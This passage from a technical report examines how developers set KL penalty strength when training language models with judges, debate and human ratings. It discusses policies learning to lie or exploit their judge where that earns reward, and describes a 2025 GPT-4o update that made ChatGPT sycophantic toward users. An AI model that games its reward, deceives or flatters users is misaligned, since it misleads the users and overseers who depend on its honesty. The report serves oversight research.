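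Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at classifying answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two original pairings where debate did not help. Among the correct verdicts they reviewed from the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. In every pairing, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to make debate help.

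They advise developers to compare the critic with the judge on the target tasks before using debate to supply rewards. This is sound advice, but the comparison needs many labels from those tasks. With nearly 1,000 code problems per pairing, they could rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points in the two unhelpful cases. With 120 logic puzzles, the 95% interval for the Gemini pair's gain ran from 6 to 23 points.

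The audit should also look separately at cases where the critic is wrong. In the three pairings that Elasky and colleagues examined, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identifies) was 0.25 to 0.41 lower when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's claims without checking them, though those questions may also have been harder. Training could make the critic's errors more common, so a developer would need to repeat the audit as the critic changes.

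### Scoring the incentive to be honest

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare oversight methods. A judge that believed everything a model told it would be highly accurate if the model were usually truthful, but it would provide no oversight. In a small test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

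Their benchmark instead measures how much more an agent earns by telling the truth. It instructs the agent to argue for the true answer and then, separately, for a false one, and calculates

agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer) − log(judge's belief in the false answer).

The judge's belief in each answer comes from the run in which the agent argued for that answer. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29.

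If the training reward were the logarithm of the judge's belief, the exact solution would multiply the odds of truth over falsehood by exp(difference/β). With a difference of 0.29 and β = 0.1, those odds would rise about 18-fold. A negative difference would make lies more common.

An average difference can hide this danger. Suppose the difference is +0.3 on 90% of questions and −0.3 on the rest, and the reference model lies 1% of the time. The average is +0.24, which favours honesty. Yet the overall rate of lying rises to 1.7% at β = 0.1 and 8% at β = 0.05, because the policy learns to lie on the questions where lying earns more reward. To choose β, a developer would need to know the whole distribution of differences on the target tasks.

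Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate gave the strongest incentive for truth, while consultancy did worse than a judge that heard no arguments. They stress that the results depend on how well current models can imitate a dishonest agent when told to. The benchmark also needs the correct answers, so it can compare oversight methods only on labelled tasks.

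### Buying labels for the hard tasks

A developer who doubts that β will transfer could pay experts to label some answers to the hard tasks themselves. To distinguish two rates of dishonesty, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels needed for each setting is roughly

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Dishonest answers at the two settings | Labels per setting | Labels for four settings |
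|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 310 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 9,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 94,000 |

If each label takes an expert an hour, comparing four KL penalty settings with lie rates near 5% and 10% would take about a year of full-time work. A large developer may be able to pay for that, but not for the labels needed to detect a doubling of very rare lies. For comparison, Cundy and Gleave built their lie detector from 3,250 labelled scenarios.

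The developer needs more labels if the experts make mistakes. Suppose they miss 20% of dishonest answers and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. True dishonesty rates of 5% and 10% then look like 8.75% and 12.5%, and the developer needs about 1,060 labels per setting instead of 430. If the experts miss exactly the lies that fool the judge, collecting more labels will not help.

Giving both policies the same questions saves the most labels when the less honest policy lies on every question where the more honest one does. About 155 questions, or 310 labels, would then be enough to distinguish a 5% lie rate from a 10% one. The developer could also start from a β tuned elsewhere and check only whether it makes the policy less honest than the reference model, which requires one comparison instead of a search.

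*Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) proves that many weak labels, which are easy to collect, can speed up learning from n strong labels, which are hard to collect. Error can then shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many strong labels instead of a hundred times as many. The improvement depends on how closely the weak labels relate to the strong ones. Judge scores could serve as weak labels before training, but a policy that learns to exploit the judge weakens that relationship.

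### Reusing one set of labels

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have a similar problem. They choose between policies using records of what another policy did, because trying each one could be slow or dangerous, as with medical treatments. A standard method is importance weighting. In oversight training, the developer would label answers from the reference model once, then estimate any policy's rate of dishonesty by weighting each labelled answer by π(y)/π₀(y), so that an answer the new policy gives three times as often as the reference model counts three times as much.

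The method needs no assumption about the judge, and the same labels serve every β. But its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves away from the reference model. By a common rule of thumb, n labels are worth only n/(1 + χ²) labels collected from the new policy, where χ² is the divergence from the theory section. Since 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL),

effective number of labels ≤ n · exp(−KL).

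With 3,000 labels, the limit is about 1,100 at 1 nat, 150 at 3 nats, and less than 1 at 10 nats. The actual number can be much lower. In the original three-answer example, 3,000 labels are worth about 580 at β = 0.1 but only 18 at β = 0.05.

The estimate can also be falsely reassuring. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million answers, 3,000 labelled answers will almost certainly contain none, and reweighting them cannot show how common that exploit has become. Importance weighting is therefore most useful for comparing strong penalties. To check a weaker penalty, the developer has to label the trained policy's own answers.

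## How developers set the penalty in practice

Since 2019, some developers have published the penalty strengths they used in real training runs and explained how they chose them. Most could rely on people's ratings or on problems with known answers, so their methods apply only partly to tasks where nobody can measure honesty.

### From a KL target to a fixed coefficient

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 at OpenAI on people's choices between short texts. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

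error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 updates. If the controller acts once per batch, a run of about 2,000 batches leaves plenty of time to correct a poor starting value.

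The controller finds β, but developers still have to choose the target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used 10 nats for positive text and 6 nats for vividly descriptive text. If a policy always uses a trick that appears in a fraction p of the reference model's answers, its divergence is log(1/p). A target of 6 nats therefore lets the policy always use a trick that appears in one in 400 of the reference model's answers, and a target of 10 nats allows one that appears in one in 22,000. Choosing between these targets requires the same evidence about true quality as choosing β.

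A controller can also overcorrect. In one run from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), β started at 0.05 and the reward began to fall partway through training. The researchers explain that the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the growing penalty outweighed the reward.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most of the recent implementations had moved to a fixed coefficient, although Hollinsworth and colleagues used a controller again in 2026. The 2024 study set β to 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models with 70 billion parameters. The lower value helped with those models but not with smaller ones. This agrees with the gold-model experiments, where a larger reward model could withstand more optimisation.

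### When people can rate the answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with β = 0.02. The researchers tried a range of values and had people rate the answers from 1 to 7. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This is the ordinary way to tune β, and it was possible because contractors could judge most answers to customers' requests, such as summaries and brainstorming.

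The ratings measured overall quality. The researchers say that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which they could not observe, so they measured truthfulness separately. Most of their models were more truthful than GPT-3, except the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size on a set of questions that often lead models to give false answers. The researchers had trained it with the same KL coefficient, β, as the larger models, so a coefficient that produces good overall ratings can still come with a loss of truthfulness at one model size.

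A strong penalty also failed to preserve some of the original model's abilities. Reinforcement learning had lowered scores on public tests of skills such as reading comprehension. Raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, did not fully restore them, and it greatly reduced the reward on validation prompts. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training worked better. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the training prompts, so the policy can change on other prompts without being penalized. Likewise, a penalty applied during debates may do little to keep a model honest in other settings.

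People's ratings can mislead a developer too. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The policies learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers suspect that labellers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. Copying did make the summaries accurate. After training, 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 before, but the researchers had wanted a different kind of summary. Choosing β by the same labellers' ratings would have favoured copying at every setting.

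### Dropping the penalty for checkable tasks

Several groups that train models to reason have removed the KL penalty. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University argue in *DAPO* (2025) that the penalty suits training meant to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much. Learning to reason at length can change a model's output greatly, so they consider the restriction unnecessary. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, because reward models are prone to exploitation.

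A 32-billion-parameter model trained without the KL penalty scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reached 47% from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because the breakdown of the gains covers five other changes but not that one.

DAPO still limits each update through clipping, which removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) more than 28% above what it was when the policy generated the current batch of answers. But this starting point is reset with each batch, so clipping does not keep the policy near its original reference model. A token that starts at 1% could reach 85% after 18 batches of 28% increases.

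In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The model with neither had the highest average score across two mathematics tests and a science test. They added that the KL terms slowed training, used computing resources, and created more settings to tune. *UloRL* (2025), another method for training models to reason, also leaves out the penalty, as DAPO does.

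These results provide little evidence about training on a judge's opinion. Hu and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with a reference answer, and excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule could not evaluate them well. Reference answers provide validation data as well as a reward, so a developer can remove the penalty, check accuracy on new problems, and restore the penalty if accuracy falls. With a model judge, removing the penalty can be disastrous, as it was for Ackermann and colleagues' larger policy.

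Validation may miss dishonesty even when the answers are known. Hu and colleagues found that their largest model also improved on two broad tests of knowledge, but neither test measures whether a model misleads people about how it reached an answer.

### Varying the penalty by domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term as an option and reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths. For mathematics, it reports that a weak penalty or none can work better. DeepSeek used rules to score the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model to score general requests, each with its own rubric. The company's explanation gives no coefficients for the domains, so it supports varying β but does not help a developer choose β for tasks scored by a reward model.

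*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained with settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek work. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations. But a model that grades itself may make the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering. The judge also changes during the run, so the suitable β may change too.

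DeepSeek then combined the specialists through distillation, which pulls the final model towards models that have already been through reinforcement learning. If a specialist has learned to exploit its judge, the final model may learn to do the same. Resetting the reference model can preserve such a habit in a similar way.

DeepSeek's September 2026 release changed little about the method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's gains to training tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to verify. Making more tasks verifiable means less of the training depends on a judge, but it doesn't settle what β should be for the remaining tasks.

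### Why a published coefficient is hard to reuse

The published settings vary widely:

| Source | Task | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Positive text; descriptive text | Targets of 10 and 6 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues | News summaries; Reddit summaries | β = 0.1 and 0.03 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Customers' requests | β = 0.02 |
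| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Learning from preferences | β = 0.05, or 0.0325 with 70B reward models |
| *DAPO* | Mathematics | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Mathematics and reasoning | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Several domains | Varies, with little or none for mathematics |

The same β can produce penalties of very different strength. The strength depends on the scale of the reward, and Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a variance of 1 under the reference model, which other developers may not do. It also depends on how developers count KL. In InstructGPT and *Safe RLHF* (2023), every token incurs a penalty but the reward model scores only the finished answer, so the penalties add up over the answer. Subtracting β times the average KL per token from the same reward would be a far weaker penalty. (The standard GRPO formula also divides by length, but it divides the reward term too,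 so the balance is unchanged.) Developers also have to estimate KL from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the simplest estimator, the log of the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities, works as intended when developers subtract it from the reward. If they put it directly in the loss, its average effect is zero, whatever β is.

GRPO's usual KL estimator has a different fault, which DeepSeek corrected in V3.2. It pushes too hard on tokens to which the policy gives a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the policy samples a token to which it gives probability 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.1, the usual estimator pushes the token's log probability up with a weight of 99β, while the corrected one uses 4.6β. DeepSeek found that this excessive push could make training unstable. A developer who adopts the correction may therefore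 need to retune β.

As warned earlier about debate, a dominant critic can shrink the differences between judge scores until a fixed β becomes too strong. Reward scaling affects whether this happens. GRPO, as described in DAPO, divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of answers. If every difference shrinks tenfold, the division cancels the change, and β keeps its relative strength. But tiny, possibly meaningless differences in the judge's scores then count as much as large ones. V3.2 subtracts the group's average without dividing, so the warning would still apply to it.

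### A harm that testing missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its offline tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

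This is good evidence that a developer can miss a harmful effect of a reward even after extensive testing. The trial with users was a weak check on a reward based on user feedback, because people who enjoy flattery may approve of it in both the trial and the feedback. The expert testers gave a more independent warning.

OpenAI published no KL coefficient or divergence for the update, and its explanation concerns the mix of rewards, so the episode doesn't show that the KL penalty was too weak. In principle, a stronger penalty would have reduced the effect of the change. Suppose the new reward raised a flattering answer's score by 0.15 relative to a plain one. Under the exact solution, the odds of flattery would rise 20-fold at β = 0.05 but only 1.35-fold at β = 0.5. The stronger penalty would have limited useful changes in the same way.

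### What closed developers leave out

In 2022, OpenAI published both the KL coefficient for InstructGPT and the human ratings behind it. Developers of closed models now generally disclose much less. The DAPO researchers say that public accounts of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, conceal key details of training, although DeepSeek releases its models openly. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their debate-training algorithm proprietary and report no KL coefficient.

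To reuse a developer's KL coefficient, others would also need to know which reference model the developer used and whether it changed during training, how the developer scaled the reward and estimated KL, how far the policy ended up from the reference model, and what test the developer used to choose between settings. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a closed developer chose its penalty using honesty labels, general user ratings or benchmark scores, or whether it used a KL penalty at all.
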